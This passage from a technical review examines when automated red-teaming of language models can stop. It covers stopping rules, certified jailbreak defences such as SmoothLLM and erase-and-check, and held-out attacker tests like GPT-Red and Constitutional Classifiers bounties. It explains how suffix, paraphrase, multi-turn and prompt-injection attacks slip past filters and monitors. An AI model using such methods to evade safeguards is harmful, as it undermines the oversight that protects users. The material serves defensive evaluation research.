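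An attacker that has reached equilibrium isn't necessarily a good tester either. In Leduc, a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly unexploitable player against a weak one. The strong player won only 30% of what a best response would have won, because its strategy was designed to be safe against everyone rather than to punish this opponent's mistakes. This is another reason to estimate s with an attacker trained specifically against the frozen final defence.

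Their chess experiment suggests that a clean round can miss remaining weaknesses. The learned opponent could beat a chess program early in the program's training but could not beat later versions. Those versions were not perfect, since the program could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, above level 5. The researchers think their opponent never beat the later versions by chance and so had no successes to learn from. An automated red-teamer rewarded only for successful attacks could get stuck in the same way once a system blocks all its early attempts.

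In Go, by contrast, the learned opponent reliably beat a program that had won every game against two older Go programs. It exploited how the program handled scoring at the end of the game. Giving the program more computation made the weakness take longer to find but did not remove it. The exploit worked only under the scoring rules that most computer Go systems use, because human players would have removed the dead stones and declared the program the winner. A red-teaming result can similarly depend on its judge.

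All of these searches give only a lower limit on what an attacker can gain. If a learned attacker succeeds 15% of the time, the developer knows that the worst case is at least 15%. The developer also needs e to get an upper limit.

### Why a score that stops changing is weak evidence

Since e is hard to measure, some researchers stop when the value of the game among known strategies no longer changes. As with MAGIC's plateau, though, the value may have settled only because the search failed to find a better attack.

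Frost, Amir and Bopardikar (2026) faced this problem in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, which studies a game where one team tries to reach flags on a map and the other tries to tag the attackers. The attackers chose among three fixed ways of moving. The defenders had one way of moving but could choose which parts of the map each of them saw. The researchers could test all three attacks, but the defence had far too many options to test, so they trained a neural network to search for good ones.

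They stopped when the value changed by less than a set threshold and the latest search had added no new attack. They call the result an "empirical equilibrium" because they have no bound on the network's error.

The smallest experiment shows why the value alone isn't enough to decide when to stop. On a 12-location map, the attacker at first captured the flag every time. The network found a defence that stopped this attack, but the attacker switched to another that worked, so the value stayed at one capture. A stopping rule based only on the value would have ended the run there. Because a new attack had appeared, the algorithm continued, and the value fell to 0.5 and eventually to zero.

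When the value is zero, Frost and colleagues can be certain that the defence is optimal, provided their payoff estimates are accurate, because the number of captures cannot be negative. In other trials, on larger maps, the search sometimes brought no improvement, and they could not always tell whether a better defence existed.

In their game, the search for defences is uncertain, but they can still calculate how well the final defence does against the worst of the three attacks. A red-teaming loop usually has a more dangerous uncertainty, because its search for attacks is incomplete. An attack success rate of zero then doesn't prove that the search found the best attack. Only a rate of 100% would, since no attack can do better.

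*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) uses a game in which stagnation looks even worse as a stopping rule. Two players each choose a whole number from 0 to some maximum. If the numbers are equal, neither player scores. Otherwise the player with the higher number wins one point, or two if the numbers differ by exactly one.

If both players start with 0, the best response is 1, which wins two points. Once both players know 0 and 1, they both choose 1, and the best response is 2. This continues up to the maximum. The value among known strategies is zero at every iteration, so stopping when this value stops changing would halt the process almost immediately. Zero is also the correct value of the full game, but until the players reach the maximum, an opponent with the right new number can still win two points. With numbers of up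 to 20 binary digits, double oracle would need about a million iterations to reach the maximum.

Zhang and Sandholm chose this game to show how badly double oracle can do. They report that it usually converges quickly in practice, often within tens or hundreds of iterations even for very large games. That is a good reason to use it, but a developer can't infer from its typical speed that a particular loop has finished.

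### Exploitability in the Gamified Red-teaming Solver

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* introduced the Gamified Red-teaming Solver in 2023, an early attempt to apply PSRO to language models. The solver kept populations of attackers and defenders, all with about 3 billion parameters, and had them hold three-turn conversations. New attackers earned a reward for drawing harmful answers and for differing from the existing attackers.

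The populations made a difference. A defender trained against a single fixed attacker averaged a toxicity score of −9.65 (below zero is safe) against that kind of attacker, but +7.43 against an attacker from the solver. Testing it only against the kind of attacker it had trained with would have wrongly suggested that red-teaming could stop.

Over 15 iterations, measured exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8. The paper takes this as a sign that the game had approached an equilibrium, but the algorithm has no numerical threshold for stopping and just labels its output an approximate equilibrium. That label means little without a stated tolerance, because any pair of strategies is an approximate equilibrium if the tolerance is large enough.

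The 0.8 is also hard to convert into a risk of harmful answers. It is in units of the toxicity score and combines what the attacker and the defender could each gain by switching. Suppose a new attack changed the score from −8 to +8 in 5% of conversations and left the rest unchanged. The average would rise by only 0.8, even though the attack produced harmful answers in 5% of conversations. The estimate also depends on how good the best responses were, and the paper doesn't bound their error.

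The paper proves convergence only in the limit of a long process in which the reward for variety gradually disappears, so the result doesn't give the distance from equilibrium after 15 iterations. At that point, the defenders gave harmful answers to about 1% of the human-written prompts that opened each conversation, down from 52%. In later turns, when the trained attackers wrote the prompts, about 10% of attempts still succeeded.

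### An average that hides a successful attack

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) describes the Purple Agent, which looks for weaknesses near the current conversation by simulating prompts that an attacker might try next. The agent stores any prompts that produce a jailbreak, then blocks new prompts that are very similar in meaning to a stored one.

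The goal is a "local ε-equilibrium". A conversation meets this condition if it has not produced a jailbreak and the *average* success rate of sampled changes to the prompt is at most ε. An ordinary approximate equilibrium instead limits the gain from the *best* change. The difference matters because an attacker doesn't have to choose prompts at random.

Suppose that one of 1,000 nearby prompts always produces a jailbreak and the others never do. The average success rate is 0.1%, so the conversation meets a 1% limit, but an attacker who finds that prompt will succeed every time. A developer who tests 100 of the prompts at random has a 90% chance of missing it and measuring a success rate of zero.

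The definition is also local. It covers only changes that the simulated attacker samples around one conversation, so it does not apply to an attacker who starts with a completely different approach.

In experiments on DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, Han and Zhu compared the number of successful jailbreaks with and without the defence. These are averages over five runs against the stronger of their two attackers:

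| Attacker's search steps | Jailbreaks without the defence | Jailbreaks with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| 200 | 79.0 | 39.4 |

The defence cut the number of jailbreaks by half or more. But quadrupling the number of steps from 50 to 200 produced almost eight times as many jailbreaks against the defended model, so the number per step roughly doubled, from 0.1 to 0.2. If the defence had made further search unproductive, this rate should have fallen. The benefit was also smaller on Llama-3.1-70B, where the defence reduced the average from 33.8 jailbreaks to 27.2 over 100 steps.

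Han and Zhu plotted the jailbreaks by meaning and found that the defence replaced dense clusters with isolated points, each of which was still a successful jailbreak. They call this change a "geometric certificate" of equilibrium. The change is good evidence that blocking prompts near known attacks breaks up the clusters, but it doesn't prove a bound on failure.

### Two gates for a customer-service agent

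*RL-ADA* (Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji, 2026) gives an explicit rule for when to stop. Its system trains a banking support agent against a simulated customer who tries to make the agent use the wrong tool, such as one that passes a disputed charge to a human instead of filing a dispute. After each match of 180 conversations, the weaker side retrains while the other stays fixed.

Training stops when the support agent has won at least 60% of conversations in two consecutive matches and its win rate has changed by no more than five percentage points between them. There must be at least three matches, and training ends after eight in any case. The rule stopped the experiment at match 5:

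| Match | Side retrained before the match | Support agent's win rate | Change from the previous match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | 59% | None |
| 2 | Support agent | 68% | +9 points |
| 3 | Customer | 56% | −12 points |
| 4 | Support agent | 64% | +8 points |
| 5 | Customer | 62% | −2 points |

The stopping rule's five-point limit is too tight for the noise in the results. Narayanan and colleagues averaged each match over two runs and report a standard deviation of eight points. They caution that differences below about ten points are "directional only".

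If eight points is the standard error of each win rate, and the errors are independent and roughly normal, the difference between two matches has a standard error of √2 × 8, or 11.3 points. Two matches with the same true win rate would then pass the five-point test only 34% of the time. If the true win rate had changed by ten points, they would still pass 24% of the time, so a pass is only slightly more likely when the system is stable than when it has changed that much.

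Larger matches would help. At a win rate of 62%, each match would need about 720 independent conversations to estimate a difference to within five points at 95% confidence. It might need more if results also vary between runs for reasons other than chance in individual conversations.

Narayanan and colleagues present the rule as a practical substitute for exploitability, arguing that playing a newly trained side against a fixed opponent approximates a best response. But each retraining lasted only 80 steps, so the approximation may be poor. The rule also doesn't require that the attacker was the side just retrained. If the support agent retrained and learned nothing, its win rate could stay the same and satisfy the rule, even though nobody had tried a new attack. A better version would count only matches that follow a serious attempt to improve the attacker.

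Even a perfectly measured pass would not mean the agent was safe, because it was still losing 38% of its conversations when training stopped. On 12 separate test scenarios, the share that met all the criteria for success rose from 25% to 50%, but the share that failed outright stayed at 33%.

Narayanan and colleagues distinguish ending training from approving a release. They recommend a separate deployment test for critical situations such as fraud and identity checks, in which the agent might have to win at least 90% of conversations against the latest attacker. That threshold may still be too low for a bank, since it allows s to be as high as 10%. The test also doesn't measure e.

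## Certificates for a defined set of inputs

The bound s + e is of little use unless the developer knows how far its attacker's search falls short of the best attack. A certificate can avoid the search by fixing in advance which inputs it covers. It might cover every prompt that adds a short string to a known harmful request, or give a failure rate for conversations drawn at random from a stated collection. It doesn't apply to any other input, so its value depends on whether real attacks fall within the set.

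### A vote among altered copies

In 2023, some of the most effective automated attacks on language models worked by adding a machine-generated suffix, usually gibberish, to a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that these suffixes were fragile. For some kinds of random change, altering 10% of a suffix's characters cut the attack success rate below 1% of prompts. Their defence exploits this fragility:

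1. Make N copies of the incoming prompt and randomly change a fixed share of the characters in each.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Have a judge label each answer safe or unsafe.
4. If more than half are unsafe, return one of the unsafe answers. Otherwise, return a safe one.

Let α be the chance that one altered copy draws a safe answer. If the copies are independent, the chance that the defence returns a safe answer is the sum, over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N, of

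C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t),

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to pick t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the terms for five to ten safe copies are

2.64% + 8.81% + 20.13% + 30.20% + 26.84% + 10.74% = 99.4%.

The vote improves on a single answer only when most copies are safe. The defence succeeds 37% of the time at α = 0.4 and 3.3% of the time at α = 0.2.

Even the 99.4% figure applies only to a single try. The defence makes new random changes each time, so an attacker who sends the same prompt 100 times has a 47% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. The formula also assumes a perfect judge. With such a judge, a developer could do better than a majority vote by returning a safe answer whenever at least one copy produced one. With α = 0.8, this method would fail about once in ten million tries.

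### How many changed characters break an attack

The binomial formula is ordinary probability, but finding α is difficult. Robey and colleagues make what they call a simplifying assumption, that each suffix is "k-unstable". This means that the attack always fails if k or more of the suffix's characters change and always works otherwise. α is then the chance that the random changes alter at least k characters of the suffix.

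Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it on two small models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, starting from 500 malicious prompts. The success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it levelled off above zero. They therefore assume only that an attack with k or more changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε. This gives

α ≥ (1 − ε) × (chance that at least k changes land in the suffix).

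In their worked case, a company accepts ε = 5%. The curve they fitted for Llama 2 is

success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which drops below 5% at k = 6. If the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24, the chance that at least six changes land in the suffix is 97.8%. α is then at least 92.9%, and ten copies give a safe answer more than 99.99% of the time. A company that wanted ε = 1% would find no suitable k, because the curve never falls below 1.3%.

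The 99.99% figure is too optimistic because the fitted 5% is an average over many attacks, and the formula requires a separate value for each attack. Suppose one suffix in 20 still works after every alteration and the rest work after none. The average is still 5%, but the vote always fails on that one suffix, so the defence stops 95% of attacks however many copies it makes.

The constants also depend on the model, the attack and the type of alteration. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR, in which a language model rewrites a request in fluent prose until the target complies, survived character changes much better than gibberish suffixes did. This is presumably because a persuasive paragraph is still persuasive with a few typos.

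### Erasing the added text

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed erase-and-check, a defence that needs no assumption about fragility. It removes tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a maximum of d. A filter labels the original prompt and each shortened version harmful or safe. If it labels any of them harmful, the procedure blocks the prompt.

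If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the procedure catches the attack whenever the filter would flag that request on its own. The share of these attacks it is certain to catch is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which a developer can measure without running any attacks. On a standard set of harmful requests, this accuracy was 92% for a filter built on Llama 2 and 100% for a small classifier trained for the task. With d = 20, these filters wrongly blocked 3% and 2% of safe prompts, respectively.

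The guarantee covers at most d added tokens, and the number of checks it requires depends on where the attacker can put them. For a 100-token prompt and d = 20, it requires 21 checks if the attacker can only add a suffix, and about 1,800 if the attacker can insert a single block anywhere. If the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, covering only three of them takes about 167,000 checks.

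The guarantee is also poorly suited to indirect prompt injection. If an attacker hides an instruction in the middle of a 300-word email, the procedure would have to erase most of the email to isolate it.

Erase-and-check also does not cover an attacker who replaces words in the request itself. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with another vote. The defense classifies many copies of a prompt as safe or harmful, each showing only a random selection of the user's tokens. Changing a few tokens can affect only the copies that show at least one of them.

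Suppose the user's text has 100 tokens and each copy shows ten of them. An attacker who changes five tokens affects about 42% of copies, so a "harmful" verdict is certain to survive only if it started with more than 92% of the vote. The inequality printed in the paper is looser and would certify a verdict with 60% of the vote, even though the attacker could cut that to 18%. A developer who relies on a certificate should therefore check the proof as well as the assumptions.

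### Sampling whole conversations

These defences certify a verdict on one prompt, but an attacker can also spread a request over several turns. If each turn is safe with probability 99%, multiplying the single-turn guarantees gives a bound of only 82% over 20 turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives tighter bounds from how conversations cluster by meaning and how the model's safety margin changes between turns.

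Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, instead sample whole conversations. Their framework, C3LLM, starts from a harmful goal and a set of 100 related but less harmful questions, which language models wrote. It links questions that are similar in meaning and draws conversations in four ways:

- **Random:** any questions in any order, with a 20% chance of adding a known jailbreak prompt to each.
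- **Related:** each question is linked to the one before.
- **Targeted:** the same, but the last question must be close to the harmful goal.
- **Adaptive:** the next question tends to be closer to the goal if the model answered the last one, and further away if it refused.

The main experiment covered 28 chemical and biological goals and 40 cybercrime goals. For each goal and sampling method, Wang and colleagues drew 50 conversations and had GPT-4o judge whether any answer revealed the harmful information.

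They then calculated a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure rate. If the true rate were at the lower limit, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many failures as they did, and if it were at the upper limit, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. With no failures in 50 conversations, the interval runs from 0% to 7.1%.

For the cybercrime goals, these are the median lower and upper limits on the share of conversations that fail:

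| Model | Random | Related | Targeted | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
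| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

These models are now old, but the comparison between methods is still useful. Wang and colleagues emphasise the lower limits, which show that a model is dangerous. A developer deciding whether to stop red-teaming needs the upper limits, and 50 conversations are too few to make them small. Getting the upper limit down to 0.15% would take nearly 2,500 conversations for each goal and method, all without a failure. The table also shows medians, so up to half of the goals can have higher limits than those listed.

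### Certificates for any family of prompts

C3LLM's sampling rules are specific to its question graphs. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such rules for other tasks. Each run of a Lumos program draws random items from a graph, turns them into a prompt, sends it to the system and records the judge's verdict. Lumos repeats this a set number of times and calculates an interval.

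In one test, two models that read images answered questions about simulated driving scenes, and each accuracy interval came from 200 scenes. When asked whether a right turn was possible, which it always was, Qwen2-VL had an interval of 78–88% in clear weather but only 3–10% in heavy rain. A single interval over mixed weather would have hidden this difference. When asked whether the car needed to stop, the same model did better in rain (79–90%) than in clear weather (49–61%).

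A privacy test shows how much the definition of failure matters. Chaudhary and colleagues put random jailbreak instructions before prompts that invited a model to reveal an email address. For each of 50 prompts, they used a tool called Beaver to bound the total probability of every answer that kept the address private. They then used a Bernstein interval to combine the 50 results, since it works for values between 0 and 1 as well as for yes-or-no outcomes. Averaged over ten tests, the limits on the probability that Qwen3-4B kept the address private were 52% and 76%, so the model had at least a 24% chance of leaking it.

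Sampling one ordinary answer per prompt instead gave an interval of 94% to 99% for staying private. According to the paper, ordinary sampling reflects the model's default settings for choosing words, while Beaver covers everything the model could generate. This higher interval therefore applies only while those settings stay the same.

The intervals are also valid only if all runs are independent and follow the same distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues require that judges and other tools keep no memory between runs and do not change. A provider that updates a hosted judge halfway through the test would break this condition.

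### An attacker who leaves the distribution

The C3LLM results show why a narrow interval may not bound an attacker's success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the same questions, the interval was 2.8% to 20.5% under random sampling and 19.5% to 46.7% under adaptive sampling. More random conversations would have narrowed the first interval without moving it towards the second.

A certificate can also limit the success rate of an attacker who chooses conversations from a different distribution than the one sampled. If the attacker is at most L times as likely as the sampler to choose any given conversation, the attacker's success rate is at most L times the sampler's. For example, if the certified rate is at most 0.1%, an attacker with L = 10 succeeds at most 1% of the time. When L is 1,000 or more, the limit is at least 100% and so isn't useful.

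Deliberate attackers have a very large L. There are about nine billion ordered sequences of five different questions from a set of 100. If the sampler picks among them evenly, an attacker who always uses the same sequence has an L of about nine billion. A 0.1% failure rate is compatible with about nine million sequences that always cause a failure, and the attacker needs only one. If the attacker writes a question that isn't in the set, no value of L is large enough.

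The CRISP certificate for filters and the bounds from a round of attacks that found no failures have the same limitation. Like the fuzzing estimates, they all work better for accidental failures than for deliberate attacks.

### Testing the assumptions with fluent attacks

SmoothLLM and erase-and-check depend on what the attack looks like, though not on how often an attacker picks each prompt. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) tested whether such conditions hold for attacks that work through their meaning, using 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The prompts used role-play, invented scenarios and other fluent framings, so they had no gibberish suffix to scramble or erase.

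Pratap and colleagues ran these prompts against six models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and a range of defences. For each defence, they wrote down the assumption it relied on and predicted, before inspecting the results, what the data would look like if that assumption failed. An automated judge labelled the answers, and three people checked a sample. The whole audit, including a separate test of longer conversations, produced 13,800 records. These are the average results for single prompts:

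| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Votes over ten copies with changed characters | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | Filters shortened versions | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Hides some words and has the model fill them in | 10.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | Votes over paraphrases | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks statistically unusual text | 11.5% |

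No defence helped much on average. Erase-and-check had the same success rate whether it erased 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, as Pratap and colleagues had predicted for attacks that aren't confined to the end. The perplexity signal never exceeded its threshold, because the attacks read like ordinary text.

The evidence that defences make models *worse* is weaker. Pratap and colleagues highlight Phi-4, where the attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM (p ≈ 0.03), but they did not correct for having made 30 comparisons. DeepSeek-R1's rate also rose from 0% to 11% under erase-and-check, which should only be able to block prompts. Random variation, judging errors or some detail of the set-up could explain that increase, and perhaps Phi-4's too. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so most of the evidence comes from the other two.

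In the conversation test, Pratap and colleagues spread harmful requests over four turns in 6,000 conversations, while a monitor added up evidence of harm after each turn. The attack succeeded in 2,526 conversations (42%). The monitor flagged a smaller share of the successful attacks (306, or 12%) than of the failed ones (523 of 3,474, or 15%).

The monitor's stopping rule is proven to detect a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that scores rise on average once an attack begins, but here each turn looked harmless. Pratap and colleagues chose the rule themselves to have a guarantee to test. The monitor's designers hadn't specified a stopping rule, so this failure doesn't refute any guarantee of theirs.

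### Conditions a developer can check or enforce

A defender of certificates can reply that these results don't contradict any theorem. SmoothLLM's proof covers suffixes that stop working when enough of their characters change, and the audit used attacks without such suffixes. Pratap and colleagues themselves see an advantage in stated conditions, because an operator can test them before deployment. A defence supported only by good benchmark scores gives the operator no formal condition to check.

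This reply is strongest when the developer can enforce the condition. In Cheng and colleagues' defence, for example, the application fixes the system instructions and formatting, and the attacker can change only the user's text. A service that limits messages to 200 tokens could set erase-and-check's d to 199 and cover every suffix that fits. That would take up to 200 checks per message, and each check would add to the risk of blocking an innocent user.

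If outsiders can send only a date and a room number, the company can test every possible input. With 365 dates and 200 rooms, there are 73,000. If no attack succeeds in these tests, none will succeed later, provided that the assistant always gives the same answer to the same input, everything else it reads stays fixed, and the judge made no mistakes. The company can't test every possible free-form email, so it has to decide whether letting the assistant read such email is worth losing the guarantee.

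SmoothLLM's condition is harder to enforce. A developer can test whether known attacks fail when six characters change, but can't ensure that future attacks will too. The certificate therefore amounts to a prediction about future attacks, supported only by the attacks the developer tried.

### What a patch does to each certificate

A loop changes the system after every unsuccessful round, and the certificates differ in how much of the old evidence they can keep.

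| Certificate | What it rests on | After the developer retrains the model |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | How the model answers altered attacks | Measure k and ε again |
| Erase-and-check | The filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests | Still holds if the filter is unchanged |
| Token-hiding vote | The model's votes on partly hidden prompts | Recalculate the votes and the number of edits covered |
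| C3LLM and Lumos | A sample of one version's behaviour | Draw a new sample |

The proof of erase-and-check's certificate doesn't depend on the model behind the filter, so retraining that model can neither invalidate nor improve the certificate. If the developer changes the filter, they have to measure its accuracy again, but they still don't need to run any attacks. The developer should also add any new kinds of harmful request found by the red-teaming loop to the test set, since the 92% accuracy on the old requests may not hold for the new ones.

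Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that using their method in practice would require refitting the curve on data relevant to the threat. A patch that teaches the model to recognise one gibberish suffix could leave only the more robust suffixes working. The old ε would then be too low for the remaining attacks, even though the model had become safer overall.

For C3LLM and Lumos, the developer can reuse the sampling program but not the interval. Repeating C3LLM's main experiment on one new version would take 13,600 conversations. A new random sample is valid even if the developer trained on failures from the previous one, but a developer who tests several versions still has to divide the allowed error among them. If the patch trained the model to refuse those 100 questions, the new interval may be much lower even though the model is no safer against questions outside the set.

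Adaptive sampling makes it even harder to compare versions. A patched model refuses different questions, which changes the questions C3LLM selects next, so the intervals from before and after the patch describe different mixtures of conversations. To find out whether the patch helped on the original mixture, the developer would also have to test both versions on conversations drawn by a rule that doesn't depend on the model's answers.

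## Testing a finished loop with new attackers

A developer with certificates and clean rounds still doesn't know how the model would hold up against attackers nobody has tried. The developer can learn more by testing it against a held-out attacker, one that played no part in finding or patching weaknesses in the loop. Several systems that had done well against familiar attacks did much worse against new ones.

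### A second round with the same attacker

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, together with a reward model, which scores answers during training. If the reward model gives harmful answers high scores, training will encourage them. An attacking model produced 4,000 samples by combining topics, personas, goals and tactics, reusing the combinations that worked, and found weaknesses at a rate of 63.5%. The researchers then applied a single patch, repairing the reward model and retraining the language model, and the rate fell to 4.3% in a second round.

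ARES looks for faults in either model, so its discovery rate isn't quite an attack success rate. If each attempt had a 4.3% chance of producing a harmful answer, ten independent attempts would still produce at least one 36% of the time. Liang and colleagues say that the remaining failures were mostly ambiguous cases and that removing them would make the model refuse too much.

The drop from 63.5% to 4.3% shows that the patch worked against ARES's own attacks. Prompts that ARES didn't write give better evidence that it worked more widely. On two such sets of harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 25% to 5% (HarmBench) and from 21% to 3% (StrongReject), while wrongful refusals on XSTest rose from 7% to 10%. But those prompts are fixed and don't adapt to the repaired model. Liang and colleagues also state that ARES isn't designed to defend against machine-generated suffixes and may miss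 problems in long conversations or images. They leave tool use to future work, so the 4.3% figure can't be used to predict how often attacks would succeed against an assistant that acts on email.

### What GPT-Red's 0.05% averages over

OpenAI's GPT-Red, the attacker trained alongside a collection of defenders, has been used both as a new attacker and as part of a loop. As a new attacker, it attacked GPT-5.1 in a copy of an earlier prompt-injection contest. GPT-Red and human testers separately proposed attacks for the same scenarios, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. A developer who had relied on the human results would have thought most of the scenarios were safe. In terms of the s + e bound, the human search fell short by at least 71 percentage points.

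GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a close simulation of the agent, then achieved all three of its goals against the live one, including cancelling another customer's order. Limiting attempts against the live agent would have offered little protection, because GPT-Red had done most of its searching in the simulation.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* reports that, across all the attacker's attempts in held-out environments, its direct injections had an average success rate of 0.05% per attempt against the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that GPT-5.6 learned more than a list of scenarios, but much weaker evidence about how it would fare against a different attacker, because the model had been trained on GPT-Red's own attacks.

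By the k-try formula, a 0.05% chance per attempt gives 1,000 independent tries a 39% chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,000 ≈ 39%.

The average may also hide one weak environment, just as an average over 100 kinds of private data could hide the one kind that leaks.

OpenAI's other figures allow higher failure rates. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of direct injections that succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI puts their success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol at "below 10%", a limit 200 times the headline figure. For indirect injections, which are the threat to an email assistant, it reports accuracy above 97% on several benchmarks. OpenAI also found no loss of general ability and no increase in wrongful refusals, so the model probably didn't improve just by refusing more.

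### Defences that faced an adapting attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, often after testing with fixed lists of attacks or weak searches. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each defence, using gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

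The title describes the position of anyone who releases a product. The developer must commit to a defence, and attackers can then study it and choose their methods accordingly. A fixed list of attacks reverses that order, because the developer can design a defence after seeing the list.

Go programs had already shown the same pattern. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three ways to protect very strong programs against a known type of attack: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the attacks already discovered, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the effective new attacks were variants of the old type. This is discouraging for attack-and-patch loops because the defenses failed even in Go, where the rules are clear, the legal moves are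 limited, and the programs play far better than any human.

Attacks on Anthropic's Claude models show how much the measured risk depends on the attacker. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used HackAgent, an automated red-teaming tool, to attack three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. An open model without safety training served as the attacker. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

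| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive tree search, success per goal | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewrite, success per goal | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, success per attempt | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Each request got six attempts, one with each fixed disguise. Even if all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 came from different requests, the disguises worked on only about 1% of requests, compared with 8.5% for tree search. A team that stopped after testing with fixed disguises would have underestimated the risk at least eightfold.

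The comparison between the models also depends on the attack. Fable 5 looks much safer than Opus 4.8 under tree search, but it gave no answer to many of the prompts. Among prompts that did get an answer, tree search succeeded on 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. The persuasion rates, counted the same way, are still far apart, at 0.7% and 3.1%. For someone who only wants to avoid harmful answers, no answer is as good as a refusal, but that protection will disappear if a later version answers more often.

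These rates don't apply directly to Anthropic's products, because Franco did not model system prompts, filters or monitoring. Those layers would lower the real success rate.

### Constitutional Classifiers under human attack

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. To test a prototype, it gave outside testers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that drew detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded.

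The prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic changed it. In an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, the new version cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% per attempt, with no statistically significant increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack this version for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, so a five-day test would have given Anthropic a second clean result. Four participants then passed all eight, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

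The two human tests conflict less than they seem to. If universal jailbreaks turned up once every 3,700 hours on average, a 3,000-hour test would find none 44% of the time. By the rule of three, finding none in 3,000 hours only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours. These calculations treat all testers' hours as equal, which they aren't, but they show that finding no jailbreaks proves little when success is rare and each attempt is slow.

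The results are also hard to compare because the tests differed. The public attacked a revised system and had to get it to answer fewer questions. An automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally watch for suspicious users and patch weaknesses.

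Anthropic traced part of the weakness to checking questions and answers separately. Its next version used a single classifier that reads each answer together with the question, which Anthropic says cut successful attempts by human testers by more than half. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports over 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. The system refused only 0.05% of production traffic, making it far more practical than the prototype. But 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak only limits their rate to about one per 570 hours, a looser limit than the prototype had.

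*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports the first fully automated attack known to have succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed the result.

### Anvil and the limits of one strong attacker

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September.

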